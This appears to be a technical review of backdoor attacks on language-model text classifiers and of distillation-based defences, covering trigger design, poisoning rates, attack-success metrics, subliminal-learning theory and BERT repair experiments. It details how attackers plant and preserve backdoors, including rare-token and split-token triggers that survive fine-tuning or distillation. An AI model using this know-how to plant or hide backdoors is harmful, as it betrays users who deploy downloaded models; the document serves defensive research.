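# Removing Backdoors from Language Models by Distillation

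## Backdoors in language models and the two ways distillation is used against them

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which may be a word, a sentence, a grammatical structure, a writing style or a topic. On all other inputs the model behaves normally, so its users have little reason to suspect it. Backdoors are a practical danger because few people train language models from scratch. Most download weights (the numbers a model learns in training) from public repositories or pay someone else to do the training, and in both cases a stranger has controlled what went into the model.

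Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Engineers mostly use it to make small, inexpensive models from large ones. Since at least 2021, researchers have also tried using it to remove backdoors, in two nearly opposite ways. In repair, the defender keeps the poisoned model and retrains it to imitate a cleaner one. In copying, the poisoned model is the teacher, and the defender hopes that a different model will learn its everyday behaviour without the backdoor.

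### How an attacker plants a text backdoor

*MBTSAD* (Ding, Niu and Yi, 2025) illustrates backdoors with a classifier that labels film reviews "positive" or "negative". The attacker wants it to answer "negative" whenever a review contains "cf", a meaningless token that almost nobody types. (A token is the unit of text a model reads, either a word or a piece of one.) The "cf" token comes from *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020), which used it to make negative reviews come out positive. One test sentence in that paper called a film lifeless, and inserting "cf" in the middle raised the model's confidence that the sentence was positive from 0.10% to 100%.

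Attackers usually plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data. The attacker inserts "cf" into some of the positive reviews in the training set and changes their labels to "negative". In the poisoned set, "cf" predicts "negative" more reliably than any word about the film does, so the model learns to associate the token with the label through ordinary training. The other reviews never contain "cf", so this association doesn't reduce the model's accuracy on them.

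The attacker may not need to alter many samples. Dai and Chen (2019), in *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, reached a success rate of about 95% by poisoning 1% of the training data, with a whole sentence as the trigger. Ding and colleagues poison 10%. Attacks with subtler triggers have used more poisoned data. Qi, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Killer*, poisoned 20 to 30%. They tuned the rate to get the strongest attack that lowered ordinary accuracy by less than two points.

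An attacker who publishes weights must also expect the victim to fine-tune the model, since the victim will probably train it further on their own data, and this can overwrite the backdoor. Rare trigger tokens help the backdoor survive. Each token has an embedding, a vector that represents it in the model, and the embedding of a token that never occurs in the victim's data hardly changes during fine-tuning. Kurita and colleagues added two measures. They started the trigger's embedding from the average of ten words typical of the target class, and they penalised poisoning steps that worked against the expected fine-tuning. With the penalty, alone or combined with the new embedding, the trigger still flipped the classification of at least 99.8% of the test reviews after Google's text model BERT had been fine-tuned on clean data. This was true even when the attacker had to prepare the attack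 on a different collection of reviews. Accuracy on ordinary reviews was between 92.2% and 93.1%, compared with 92.9% for an unpoisoned model, so checking accuracy would not have revealed the backdoor.

A trigger word such as a stray "cf" makes a sentence look odd. *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) showed that a defender can find the trigger by deleting each word in turn and using a second language model to measure how predictable the remaining text is. The text becomes far more predictable when the trigger is removed. Sentence triggers, such as "I watched this 3D movie" inserted into a review, read more naturally.

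Syntactic triggers set off the backdoor through grammar alone, without inserting fixed words. In *Hidden Killer*, Qi and colleagues used a paraphrasing model to rewrite reviews so that they open with a subordinate clause. For example, "There is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" becomes "when you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure". In *Mind the Style of Text!*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2021) used style as the trigger, rewriting sentences in the manner of the Bible, Shakespeare, tweets, poetry or song lyrics, so that "This is an infuriating film" became "How dreadful this movie is". Because a style is less specific than a sentence structure, they also trained the victim model to tell rewritten samples from normal ones. With this extra training, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time in almost all cases.

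Models that write text rather than choose a label allow other triggers. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) test one model triggered by any mention of the company OpenAI and another triggered by the phrase "Current year: 2024". The date phrase comes from work on sleeper agents, which are language models that researchers train to behave well until a trigger appears.

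How often a trigger appears by accident matters a good deal for distillation. "cf" almost never does, but the syntactic trigger appears more often. Its template was the rarest of the candidates in the training data, but the candidates were the twenty most frequent templates in the paraphraser's own training text, and many ordinary English sentences open with a "when" clause. A topic used as a trigger appears even more often.

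These older attacks are still the standard tests. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) uses a word trigger, a phrase trigger and the same subordinate-clause template, and *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) uses that template and the style attack. Reusing the same attacks makes defences easier to compare, but it only shows whether they work against attacks that defenders already know.

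### Measuring a backdoor

Clean accuracy is the share of correct answers on inputs without a trigger. Attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the behaviour the attacker intended. To measure ASR for the film classifier, a tester inserts "cf" into positive reviews and counts how often the model answers "negative".

Including the truly negative reviews would greatly inflate the ASR. Suppose a test set has 500 positive and 500 negative reviews, and a classifier with no backdoor labels 95% of each correctly, with or without "cf". It would label 500 of the 1,000 reviews "negative", for an apparent ASR of 50%. Even without the negative reviews, the rate does not fall to zero, because clean classifiers make mistakes. Kurita and colleagues measured 4.2% on their clean sentiment model and Yang and colleagues about 6% on theirs, so a repaired classifier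 that scores 5% may have no backdoor left to remove.

The false trigger rate is the share of inputs without a trigger on which the attacker's behaviour still appears. Yang and colleagues introduced a narrower version, which counts how often fragments of a trigger set off the backdoor. They backdoored BERT with a long trigger sentence about having watched a film with friends at a nearby cinema last weekend. The full sentence worked on 95.97% of reviews, and the fragment "I have watched this movie with my friends" worked on 94.41%. A reviewer could easily type that fragment by chance and expose the backdoor.

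The false trigger rate, in the broader sense that De Muri and colleagues use, is most useful for models that write text. Their attacked models are supposed to comply with harmful requests when the trigger is present, and another language model judges the responses to 300 such requests. One publicly released poisoned model gave harmful responses to 93.3% of requests with the trigger and 12.7% without it. The gap between the two rates can distinguish a backdoor from general bad behavior, which the ASR alone cannot do.

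### How distillation works

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the method its standard form. A classifier first computes a raw score, or logit, for each class. A function called the softmax then turns the logits z into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, normally 1. If the film classifier gives a review a logit of 2 for "negative" and 0 for "positive", the probabilities are about 0.88 and 0.12 at temperature 1, and about 0.73 and 0.27 at temperature 2. Raising the temperature keeps the order the same but gives the less likely class more probability.

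The student trains to reproduce these probabilities instead of a single label, which gives it extra information about the wrong answers. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, an image model given a picture of a BMW assigns a tiny probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot". A student that matches both numbers learns which things resemble each other. With two classes, the student has only one free number to learn from. A language model produces a probability for each token in its vocabulary at every position in a text, so its student has far more to copy.

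The usual measure of mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. With p for the teacher's probabilities and q for the student's, both at temperature T, the loss is

L = T² × Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The loss is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree. Against the teacher above, an undecided student that gives each class 0.5 has a loss of about 0.33 at temperature 1. At temperature 2 the sum is 0.11, and multiplying by T² gives a loss of 0.44. The gradients, which determine how training updates the student, shrink roughly as 1/T², so without this factor a higher temperature would weaken the imitation. A defender who has true labels can add an ordinary loss on them, but distillation also works without labels because the teacher supplies the targets.

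In one of the 2015 experiments, Hinton and colleagues distilled a classifier of handwritten digits after removing every 3 from the student's data. The student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set after they corrected its bias against answering "3". It had learned the class from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher gave to other digits. This matters for backdoors because leaving something out of the data does not guarantee that the student won't learn it. It is less clear how far this applies to "cf", because a handwritten 8 can look a little like a 3, while an ordinary review contains nothing that looks like "cf".

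How closely a student can imitate its teacher depends on its access to the teacher. Sequence-level distillation needs only the teacher's written answers, which the student trains on. Logit distillation uses the KL loss and needs the teacher's output probabilities. With full access to the teacher's internals, the student can also match its hidden states, the vectors that each layer passes to the next (feature alignment), or its attention patterns (attention distillation). In on-policy distillation, the student first writes the text and the teacher then scores it token by token.

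### What repair and copying require

Repair changes the poisoned model, so the defender must have its weights and be able to train them. The defender also needs some clean data for the task and a teacher cleaner than the student. A clean teacher as good as the student would make repair unnecessary, since the defender could simply use the teacher instead. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks for LLMs with Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation*, avoid this problem by using a small teacher. They assume that the defender can download a clean BERT or GPT-2 from an official source, train it fully on clean data and use it to teach a much larger poisoned model. Ding and colleagues don't assume a clean model, because their teacher is the poisoned classifier itself after some retraining on a fifth of the clean training set.

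Retraining all of a large model takes a lot of computation, so Zhao and colleagues use LoRA (low-rank adaptation) instead. *LoRA* (2021) describes a method that freezes the original weights and trains only small matrices added to each layer. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, for example, has about 16.8 million entries. LoRA adds to it the product of two smaller matrices, which have only 65,536 entries between them if their sizes are 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, LoRA can cut the number of trained parameters by a factor of up to 10,000. However, it leaves all the poisoned weights in place, so a defender has to counteract them with the small addition. Zhao and colleagues argue that ordinary fine-tuning of this kind hardly makes a model forget a backdoor, which is why they add a teacher.

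Copying has looser data requirements because the examples need no labels. In *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data*, Pang, Sun and colleagues (2022) feed unlabelled images to a suspicious image classifier and train a student on its output probabilities with the KL loss. They reason that the backdoor changes the classifier's behaviour only on triggered inputs, so a student trained on clean ones is never exposed to it. The student starts as a copy of the suspicious model with some of its weights randomised, including a larger share in the deeper layers. With language models, the student can be a separate model. De Muri and colleagues distil poisoned versions of Meta's Llama 2 into a clean one, but they take the attacker's side and study how a backdoor might survive the process.

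| The defender needs | Repair | Copying |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the poisoned model | Its weights | Its answers or output probabilities; its weights only if the student starts from them |
| Clean data | A small set for the task, usually with labels | Inputs without triggers; labels optional |
| Another model | A cleaner teacher, which may be a retrained copy | A student, either clean or partly randomised |
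| Knowledge of the trigger | None | None, provided the inputs happen not to contain it |

The condition in the last row is that the inputs are free of the trigger, but a defender who does not know the trigger cannot check this. If the trigger is "cf", the inputs will almost certainly not contain it. If it is a mention of a well-known company, a large collection of everyday prompts will probably include it, and the student will then train on the poisoned teacher's backdoored outputs.

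### From images to text

Repair by distillation began with image classifiers. In *Neural Attention Distillation*, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021) fine-tune a copy of the poisoned network on 5% of the clean training data, freeze it as the teacher, and retrain the original poisoned network on the same data as the student. The student is trained both to classify correctly and to match the teacher's attention maps, which show where in the image a layer responds strongly. At each position, a map sums the squared activations over all of the layer's channels. The matching loss is the distance between the two networks' maps after each is scaled to length 1. Across six attacks, the average ASR fell from 99.04% to 7.22%, while clean accuracy fell from 83.50% to 80.83%. Fine-tuning alone, which produced the teacher, left an ASR of 37.36%, so the backdoor was weaker in the student than in its teacher.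 Li and colleagues suggest that this is because the summing passes a training signal even to backdoor neurons that clean images leave inactive. However, a student trained too long copies the teacher's remaining backdoor, and with 1% of the clean data the ASR stayed at 35.93%. Later groups, which were proposing competing methods, reported weaker results. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation*, found that a non-negligible ASR remained, and when Pang and colleagues reran the method on a different network, one attack still had an ASR of 52.74%.

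Someone defending an image model can crop an input or blank out a patch of it without changing the picture much. Text is made of discrete tokens, so any change to a sentence replaces, removes or splits tokens and may alter the meaning.

"Attention" has another meaning in a transformer, the design behind BERT and today's large language models. There it is a table of weights that the model computes as it processes text, recording how much each token draws on every other. A layer has several such tables, called heads, so a review of 20 tokens in a layer with 12 heads yields 12 tables of 20 by 20. These tables may reveal a backdoor. In the poisoned BERT of Yang and colleagues, nearly all the last-layer attention from the position where the model reads off its answer went to the trigger sentence in the review.

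Nearly every text classifier also starts from one of a few public sets of pretrained weights, and several defences exploit this by mixing the poisoned weights with the clean originals. Ding and colleagues object that the originals don't help once somebody has pruned the model or changed its architecture, because the two sets of weights no longer correspond.

A model that generates text has no fixed list of labels. The attacker's target may be a tone or a willingness to help with something harmful, so a tester needs a judge to recognise it. Logit distillation is also harder, because the teacher and student must divide text into the same tokens for their probabilities to be compared token by token. De Muri and colleagues therefore pair models with matching vocabularies.

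## What theory predicts about a backdoor under distillation

Repair and copying both use ordinary inputs to change how a model behaves on triggered ones. Distillation itself only minimises the average mismatch between teacher and student over the training inputs:

L(θ) = (1/N) Σₓ ℓ(f(x), g(x; θ))

Here f is the teacher, g is the student with weights θ, ℓ is a measure of mismatch such as the KL divergence, and the sum runs over the N training inputs x. If none of these inputs contains the trigger, a student with a backdoor and a student without one can have the same loss. The student's behaviour on triggered inputs then depends on its starting weights and on how training with ordinary inputs generalises. The backdoor is therefore more likely to be present after repair, where the student starts with it, than after copying, where the student usually starts without it.

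### A worked example with one trigger weight

A one-layer logistic version of the film classifier makes the argument exact. Its probability of answering "negative" is

q = σ(w·x + vt + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The vector x counts the ordinary words in the review, w holds their weights and b is a constant. The trigger feature t is 1 if the review contains "cf" and 0 otherwise, and v is its weight. Suppose poisoning has raised v to 8. A clearly positive review might have w·x + b = −3, which gives a probability of 0.047 for "negative". Inserting "cf" raises the sum to 5 and the probability to 0.993.

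Hinton and colleagues showed that, at temperature 1, the gradient of the distillation loss with respect to a logit is q − p, the student's probability minus the teacher's. The gradient with respect to the trigger weight v is therefore (q − p)t. On ordinary reviews t is 0, so this gradient is zero however much the two models disagree, and training on them never changes v. A student that starts with v = 8 therefore keeps its backdoor even if its teacher is clean, while one that starts with v = 0 doesn't acquire a backdoor even from a poisoned teacher.

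Triggered reviews in the training set would change this. If a clean teacher assigns a probability of 0.047 to the triggered review above and the poisoned student assigns 0.993, the gradient is 0.946 and training lowers v. With a poisoned teacher and a clean student, the gradient is −0.946 and training raises v. If only 1% of the reviews contain "cf", the average gradient is a hundredth as large but has the same sign.

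Weight decay shrinks weights a little at every training step, but it would remove an unused trigger weight very slowly. In the common AdamW optimiser, each step multiplies the weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ the decay coefficient. In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues train on 8,000 news articles for five passes in batches of 32, which makes 1,250 steps, at a learning rate of 0.0002. Those steps would reduce v from 8 to 7.98 with a typical λ of 0.01, and to 7.80 with λ = 0.1. The trigger "cf" stops flipping the example review only when v falls below 3, which would take about 490,000 steps at λ = 0.01, or 390 times as many as in the experiment.

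With LoRA, weight decay is counterproductive. It acts only on the small added matrices, so it shrinks the correction and pulls the model back towards its poisoned state.

### Where the argument weakens

Real networks don't reserve a weight for the trigger. The same weights process "cf" and ordinary words, so training on one input can change the output on another. After a small training step on an ordinary review x, the logit z on a different review x′ changes by approximately

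−η (q(x) − p(x)) K(x′, x), where K(x′, x) = ∇z(x′) · ∇z(x)

K, often called a kernel, measures how much the two logits depend on the same weights. In the logistic model, adding "cf" to x′ leaves K(x′, x) unchanged, so the logits with and without the trigger move by the same amount and the gap between them stays at 8. In a deep network, adding "cf" changes which hidden units are active, and therefore K, so the gap can shrink or grow.

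*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) describes a backdoor that faded under ordinary fine-tuning and one that persisted. After training on clean film reviews, the ASR of a standard attack fell from 100% to 70%, while a trigger optimised to align the backdoor's gradients with those of the clean task kept an ASR of 100%. The paper attributes the difference to this alignment. However, the standard attack also had a positive cosine similarity with the clean task (0.20), which would by itself predict a slight strengthening of the backdoor. Alignment correctly predicts which of the two backdoors lasted better, but it doesn't fully explain why the other faded.

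A teacher's probabilities on ordinary inputs may also contain traces of its backdoor, much as the digit classifier's small probabilities for "3" helped its student learn about a digit missing from the data. In the film example, poisoned reviews pair words of praise with the label "negative", which shifts the weights of those words as well as the trigger's. But if a logistic student starts with v = 0, the resulting differences in the teacher's probabilities on ordinary inputs can change only its w and b. A trace can recreate the backdoor only if the weights the student uses to reproduce that trace also affect its response to the trigger.

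*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found such traces of a simpler trait. The researchers trained small language models on documents that presented a particular animal, such as the bear, as the one people love most. A student then continued passages of general text and learned from the teacher's next-token probabilities. The student acquired the preference, although the researchers had screened the text for the animal and related words. Tokens related to the animal appeared among the teacher's ten most likely next tokens more than a hundred times as often as among the original model's. When the researchers left 43 animal-name tokens out of the loss, transfer fell sharply but did not disappear. A backdoor that stays dormant on ordinary text should be less likely to leave traces there than a preference for an animal, which is always active.

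The argument also weakens when parts of a trigger occur separately. Suppose four common words each have a weight of 2 in the poisoned film classifier. Adding one of them to the example review raises the probability of "negative" from 0.047 to 0.27, so the label is still "positive". Adding all four raises it to 0.993. A clean student that matches the teacher's probabilities on reviews that each contain only one of the words will gradually learn all four weights, and therefore the whole backdoor, without training on any review that contains the complete trigger. If it trained only on the teacher's most likely labels, it would learn none of these weights.

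De Muri and colleagues used this principle to build an attack. They found that the triggers of earlier attacks occur in about 1% or fewer of the instructions in Alpaca, a popular training set, so they concluded that distillation gives the student no signal about the backdoor. Their triggers combine tokens that are common individually but rarely occur together. They also removed instructions containing any trigger word from the clean part of the teacher's training data, so that part has no examples in which one of these words gets a harmless answer.

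### The subliminal-learning theorem

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le et al., 2025) reported that a language model with a preference for owls could pass that preference to a student through apparently unrelated number sequences, and proved a theorem about how this can happen. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) set out the core of that theorem for a teacher and student that start from the same weights.

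The teacher moves away from the shared start by a displacement Δ_T, the result of one small gradient step on some loss L_T. The student then takes one small gradient step towards matching the teacher's outputs, on any inputs at all. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of those outputs with respect to the weights. To first order, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by JΔ_T. With a squared-error loss, the student's step is therefore

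Δ_S ∝ JᵀJΔ_T

The inner product of the two displacements is proportional to ‖JΔ_T‖², which is never negative. Because the teacher moved along the negative gradient of L_T, the student's step also lowers L_T or leaves it unchanged to first order. This holds even if the student's training inputs are unrelated to L_T.

A student can satisfy the theorem without acquiring the backdoor, so the theorem does not prove that backdoors transfer. Suppose the teacher is a logistic classifier that starts with all its weights at zero and trains for one step on a triggered review labelled "negative". Ignoring the weights on ordinary words, suppose this step raises both the bias b and the weight v on "cf" to 0.5. On ordinary reviews, the teacher's outputs reflect only the change in b. If the student copies that change fully, its probability of calling a triggered review "negative" rises from 0.50 to 0.62,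 so the loss on triggered reviews falls as the theorem requires. But the probability rises equally on reviews without "cf", because the student's v is still zero. The student has acquired a general bias towards "negative", which would raise the false trigger rate as well as the ASR. Real poisoning also mixes clean and triggered examples in L_T, so the total loss can fall while the loss on triggered examples rises.

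*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar guarantee from a kernel that links the outputs the student matches to the outputs on another task. The strict version assumes that the teacher took a single step on the same example later used to test the student. With several steps and other training examples, extra terms appear that can work against the transfer.

Zhang and Chen propose a measure, χ, of how much of a hidden behaviour is recoverable from the outputs that the student matches:

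χ = (g · Δ_pub) / (g · Δ_poison)

Δ_poison is the change that poisoning made to the teacher's weights, Δ_pub is the part of that change that someone could reconstruct from the matched outputs, and g is the gradient of the hidden behaviour. If the hidden behaviour is the trigger weight of the logistic model, χ is zero on ordinary reviews.

They tested the measure, χ, on networks that classify both handwritten digits and clothing. The poisoned teacher confused trousers with sandals. The student started from clean weights and was trained only to match the teacher's digit outputs on digit images. In convolutional networks, χ and the transfer were close to zero. In a simple network with only four hidden units, χ was about 0.11 and the student made the same error 41% as often as its teacher. Transfer declined in wider networks. Text backdoors could behave differently, because a triggered review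 resembles an ordinary review far more than a sandal resembles a digit.

The theorem covers one small step, whereas distillation takes thousands. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) examined whole training runs with a digit classifier that had three spare outputs. The student started from the teacher's initial weights and learned to match only the spare outputs, on images of random noise. It reached an average accuracy of 55% on real digits, where guessing gives about 10%. The gradients of the imitation loss and the digit task were almost perpendicular, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.0075, but the similarity was positive on 78% of steps. Removing the aligned part of each update reduced accuracy to 10% without harming the imitation, so even a very weak alignment can affect what the student learns if it persists over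 many steps.

*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) proves that a trait grows over an entire run if the accumulated push towards it exceeds the accumulated disturbances. A defender can't use this condition to predict the outcome because it describes a completed run.

Researchers disagree about how much it matters in practice that teacher and student start from the same weights. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, argue that a shared start is necessary because the signal passes through accidental structure in the weights. When they added the same random noise to the weights of teacher and student, transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Google's Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. Tang and colleagues, however, found transfer between models with different initial weights. They trained students on number sequences from teachers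 that preferred a particular animal, then counted the runs in which the student's preference for that animal exceeded every control student's.

| Teacher and student (Pythia models with 160 million parameters) | Runs above every control | Median rise in the animal's probability in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
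| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |

A shared start is thus unnecessary, but it makes transfer much stronger. The training method may matter too. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports transfer with LoRA and the Adam optimiser but none with plain gradient descent, the method the theorem assumes. Tang and colleagues did get transfer with plain gradient descent, but at a much higher learning rate.

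For copying, these results favour a student unrelated to the poisoned teacher. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) showed the risk of using related models in *Beyond Owls*, where they partly transferred a backdoor between models with the same base through number sequences that contained no trigger. In repair, the theorem can help the defender. If the teacher is a retrained copy of the poisoned student, the two share a starting point, so the student should move towards whatever the retraining changed, including any weakening of the backdoor. But the theorem gives no reason to expect the student to end up cleaner than its teacher.

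### The information-bottleneck argument

Zhao and colleagues offer a different theory for W2SDefense, their method of repairing a large model with a small clean teacher. The theory uses mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. For example, if positive and negative reviews are equally common, features that determine whether a review is positive or negative carry one bit of information about its label.

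The information-bottleneck principle describes learning as a compromise between compressing the input X into features X̂ and keeping what those features reveal about the output Y. The model minimises

I(X; X̂) − βI(X̂; Y)

where β sets the balance. Zhao and colleagues argue that LoRA changes too few parameters to disturb the bottleneck formed during poisoning, and that aligning the student's features with a clean teacher's does disturb it. Their corollary is

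I(X̂_W2SDefense; Y) ≥ I(X̂; Y)

which means that the repaired student's features carry at least as much information about the output as those of a student trained without the teacher. They infer that the student forgets more of the backdoor.

They don't prove the corollary. The theorem before it only states the bottleneck objective, and they never derive the inequality from that objective or from the loss they actually train with.

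Even if the inequality is true, it doesn't imply a lower ASR. Suppose a film review classifier has two features, one that records the review's sentiment perfectly and one that records whether "cf" is present. The features carry one bit about the true label whether the trigger weight is 8 or 0. This holds even on triggered reviews, because the features still contain the sentiment and only the output layer overrides it. The poisoned classifier can therefore have an ASR of 100% while its features carry the maximum possible information about the label. Zhao and colleagues define Y as the model's output, but this doesn't help because a classifier's features always determine its output. The inequality would then only compare how varied the two models' answers are.

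The same research group has used the inequality to support the opposite conclusion. In *Breaking PEFT Limitations*, Zhao, Gan and colleagues (2024) distil a poisoned small model into a large one to plant a backdoor. Their corollary there has the same form, with the attacker's target label among the outputs, and they take the extra information to mean a stronger attack. The two cases differ in whether the teacher and data are clean, which the inequality does not take into account.

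The results for W2SDefense don't show a gain in information either. On one attack against Llama 3, ordinary LoRA training gave an ASR of 99.78% and clean accuracy of 96.05%, while W2SDefense gave 2.20% and 95.83%. If the two labels are equally common and errors are symmetrical, the model's answers carried about 0.76 bits of information about the true label after ordinary training and 0.75 after W2SDefense. The features might have carried more than the answers, but Zhao and colleagues don't report measuring this.

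Their test of the separate loss terms is more informative. In an attack with a sentence trigger, ordinary training on labels left ASRs of 83% to 100% across three models. Adding the KL loss on the teacher's probabilities left them at 69% to 91%, roughly as expected from the no-constraint argument. Adding feature alignment instead reduced them to between 5% and 33%, although the training data still contained no triggers. The logistic model can't explain that reduction. One possible reason is that a two-class output gives the student only one number to match per review, whereas the final hidden state of Llama 3 8B has 4,096. Matching so many numbers constrains far more of the weights that the trigger also uses, but theory doesn't guarantee that this will weaken the backdoor.

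### Predictions that experiments can check

- Repairing a poisoned model by matching only a clean teacher's output probabilities on trigger-free data should often leave a high ASR. Adding even a few triggered inputs with the clean teacher's answers should lower it quickly.
- A clean student should rarely learn a rare fixed trigger such as "cf" from a poisoned teacher. Transfer should increase with the frequency of the trigger, or of its parts, in the training inputs.
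- When only parts of a trigger occur, students that match probabilities should inherit more of the backdoor than students that train on the teacher's most likely answers.
- Backdoors should transfer more readily between models with the same starting weights than between unrelated ones. To count as a transferred backdoor, the ASR has to rise by more than the false trigger rate.
- Matching hidden states should change behaviour on triggered inputs more than matching a classifier's few outputs does, for better or worse.
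- A poisoned model that learns from a retrained copy of itself should inherit the copy's partial cure. If it regularly ends up cleaner than the copy, something other than the subliminal-learning theorem must explain the difference.

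## Experiments that align attention and hidden states in BERT classifiers

Two groups have tested repair by distillation on BERT-style classifiers, with opposite results. In a 2023 test, distilling from clean teachers barely weakened the students' backdoors. In a 2025 test, the teacher was a partly repaired copy of the poisoned model, and the average attack success rate (ASR) fell from 94% to 14%. The two tests also used different training text and losses, and no experiment has varied these one at a time.

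### Clean teachers that left the backdoor in place

In *Diffusion Theory as a Scalpel*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) compared their own defence, Fine-purifying, with logit distillation and with neural attention distillation (NAD), a method Li and colleagues had developed for image classifiers. Fine-purifying identifies weights that moved further during the attacker's fine-tuning than the clean task would explain, and resets them towards their public pretrained values.

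The students were poisoned versions of BERT and its close relative RoBERTa. Each model learned to sort news by topic, judge film reviews, spot duplicate questions, and decide whether a sentence answers a question. The trigger was either a rare word such as "CF" or the sentence "I watch this movie." The teachers were fine-tuned on clean data. Zhang and colleagues gave the distillation loss a weight of 100,000 and used up to 256 clean examples per class, while Fine-purifying had only eight. The table gives the ASR in percent, averaged over the four tasks.

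| Model and trigger | Before | Logit distillation | NAD | Fine-purifying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, word | 98.65 | 98.75 | 98.65 | 31.83 |
| BERT, sentence | 98.60 | 98.69 | 98.67 | 25.78 |
| RoBERTa, word | 98.92 | 97.92 | 98.96 | 17.59 |
| RoBERTa, sentence | 98.98 | 98.94 | 98.94 | 19.20 |

Distillation improved results by at most one percentage point, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that both forms were weak defences. The teachers had no backdoor, so a poor teacher can't explain the failure. The one-weight example predicts this result for logit distillation.

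Distillation did no better against a second kind of attack, in which the poisoned examples keep their correct labels. The attacker adds a pattern such as "Therefore," only to training texts that already belong to the target class. The poisoned models gave the target label to practically every text with the pattern, so their accuracy on such texts averaged 43.75%, the same as always giving one label (25% on the four-way news task and 50% on each of the others). After NAD, BERT's average accuracy on these texts was 44.73%, and after logit distillation it was 43.76%.

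The students may simply have had too little training. The study's default for defenders was 100 steps in batches of eight, or 800 examples, at a learning rate of 0.00002. If distillation also ran for 100 steps, the students can't have changed much. Their clean accuracy also suggests this, since it changed by at most 0.7 points, while Fine-purifying lowered clean accuracy by five to six points. The test is therefore good evidence against a short, gentle round of distillation on clean text, but weaker evidence against distillation in general.

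### Why clean text says little about a poisoned model's attention

NAD faces a further difficulty in transformers. In *Attention-Enhancing Backdoor Attacks Against BERT-based Models*, Lyu, Zheng and colleagues (2023) measured how much attention a clean and a poisoned BERT give to tokens. On ordinary reviews, the average was 0.039 in the clean model and 0.040 in the poisoned one. On triggered reviews, the trigger received 0.042 in the clean model and 0.125 in the poisoned one. In the 1% of attention heads with the most concentrated attention, the trigger received 0.210 of the attention in the clean model and 0.890 in the poisoned one.

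*A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs* (2022) found the same pattern across many models trained on film reviews. When a trigger appeared, attention heads that normally focus on separator tokens shifted to the trigger in 86% of the poisoned models and 1% of the clean ones. Without a trigger, these heads behaved normally.

On clean text, a defender is therefore comparing two nearly identical sets of attention tables. The tables also have rows and columns only for the tokens in the text, so a review without "cf" has no cell for attention to "cf". Training on such a review can still weaken the backdoor through shared weights, but no term in the loss is designed to do this.

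### How MBTSAD makes its own teacher

MBTSAD, the method of Ding and colleagues, changes the training text and adds further losses. The defender has 20% of the clean training data, the poisoned model and no clean model. The procedure has three steps:

1. The defender damages the clean texts by token splitting, which cuts words in two at random places. "Stirring" might become "st irring", and "beauty" might become "be auty". Each text yields three damaged versions, all with the original label.
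2. The defender retrains a copy of the poisoned model on the damaged texts, using the labels. This copy becomes the teacher.
3. The original poisoned model becomes the student. It trains on the same damaged texts to match the teacher's attention and hidden states and to give the correct labels.

Token splitting damages each text heavily, cutting ten tokens or 30% of them, whichever is more, so a 20-word sentence loses half its words. Ding and colleagues used two collections of film reviews, SST-2 (single sentences) and IMDb (full reviews). Token splitting turns a fifth of the usual 6,920 SST-2 training sentences, or 1,384, into 4,152, and 5,000 IMDb reviews into 15,000.

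### The attention loss and its companions

The attention loss adapts NAD's formula to transformer heads. For one layer, let a₁, a₂ and so on be the attention tables of its heads. The method squares every entry and adds the tables together cell by cell:

M(a) = Σⱼ aⱼ²

It then scales the teacher's and student's maps to length 1 and measures the distance between them:

d = ‖ M(a_teacher) / ‖M(a_teacher)‖ − M(a_student) / ‖M(a_student)‖ ‖

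The attention loss L_att is the sum of d over all layers.

Take a layer with two heads and the two-token text "good film". Suppose both of the teacher's heads divide their attention evenly, so every entry is 0.5. Each cell of the teacher's map is then 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, and the map already has length 1. Suppose the student's second head does the same, but its first head gives 0.9 to "good" and 0.1 to "film", whichever token it is processing. The student's map has 0.81 + 0.25 = 1.06 in both cells for "good" and 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.26 in both cells for "film". Its length is √(2 × 1.06² + 2 × 0.26²) = 1.54, so the scaled values are 0.69 and 0.17. The loss for the layer is

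d = √(2 × (0.5 − 0.69)² + 2 × (0.5 − 0.17)²) ≈ 0.54

Since no cell is negative, d can't exceed √2, or about 1.41. Squaring gives strongly focused heads more influence, which suits a defence against triggers that attract attention. However, summing the heads discards information about which head attended to which token. If one teacher head attends only to "good" and the other only to "film", a student whose heads do the reverse has a loss of zero.

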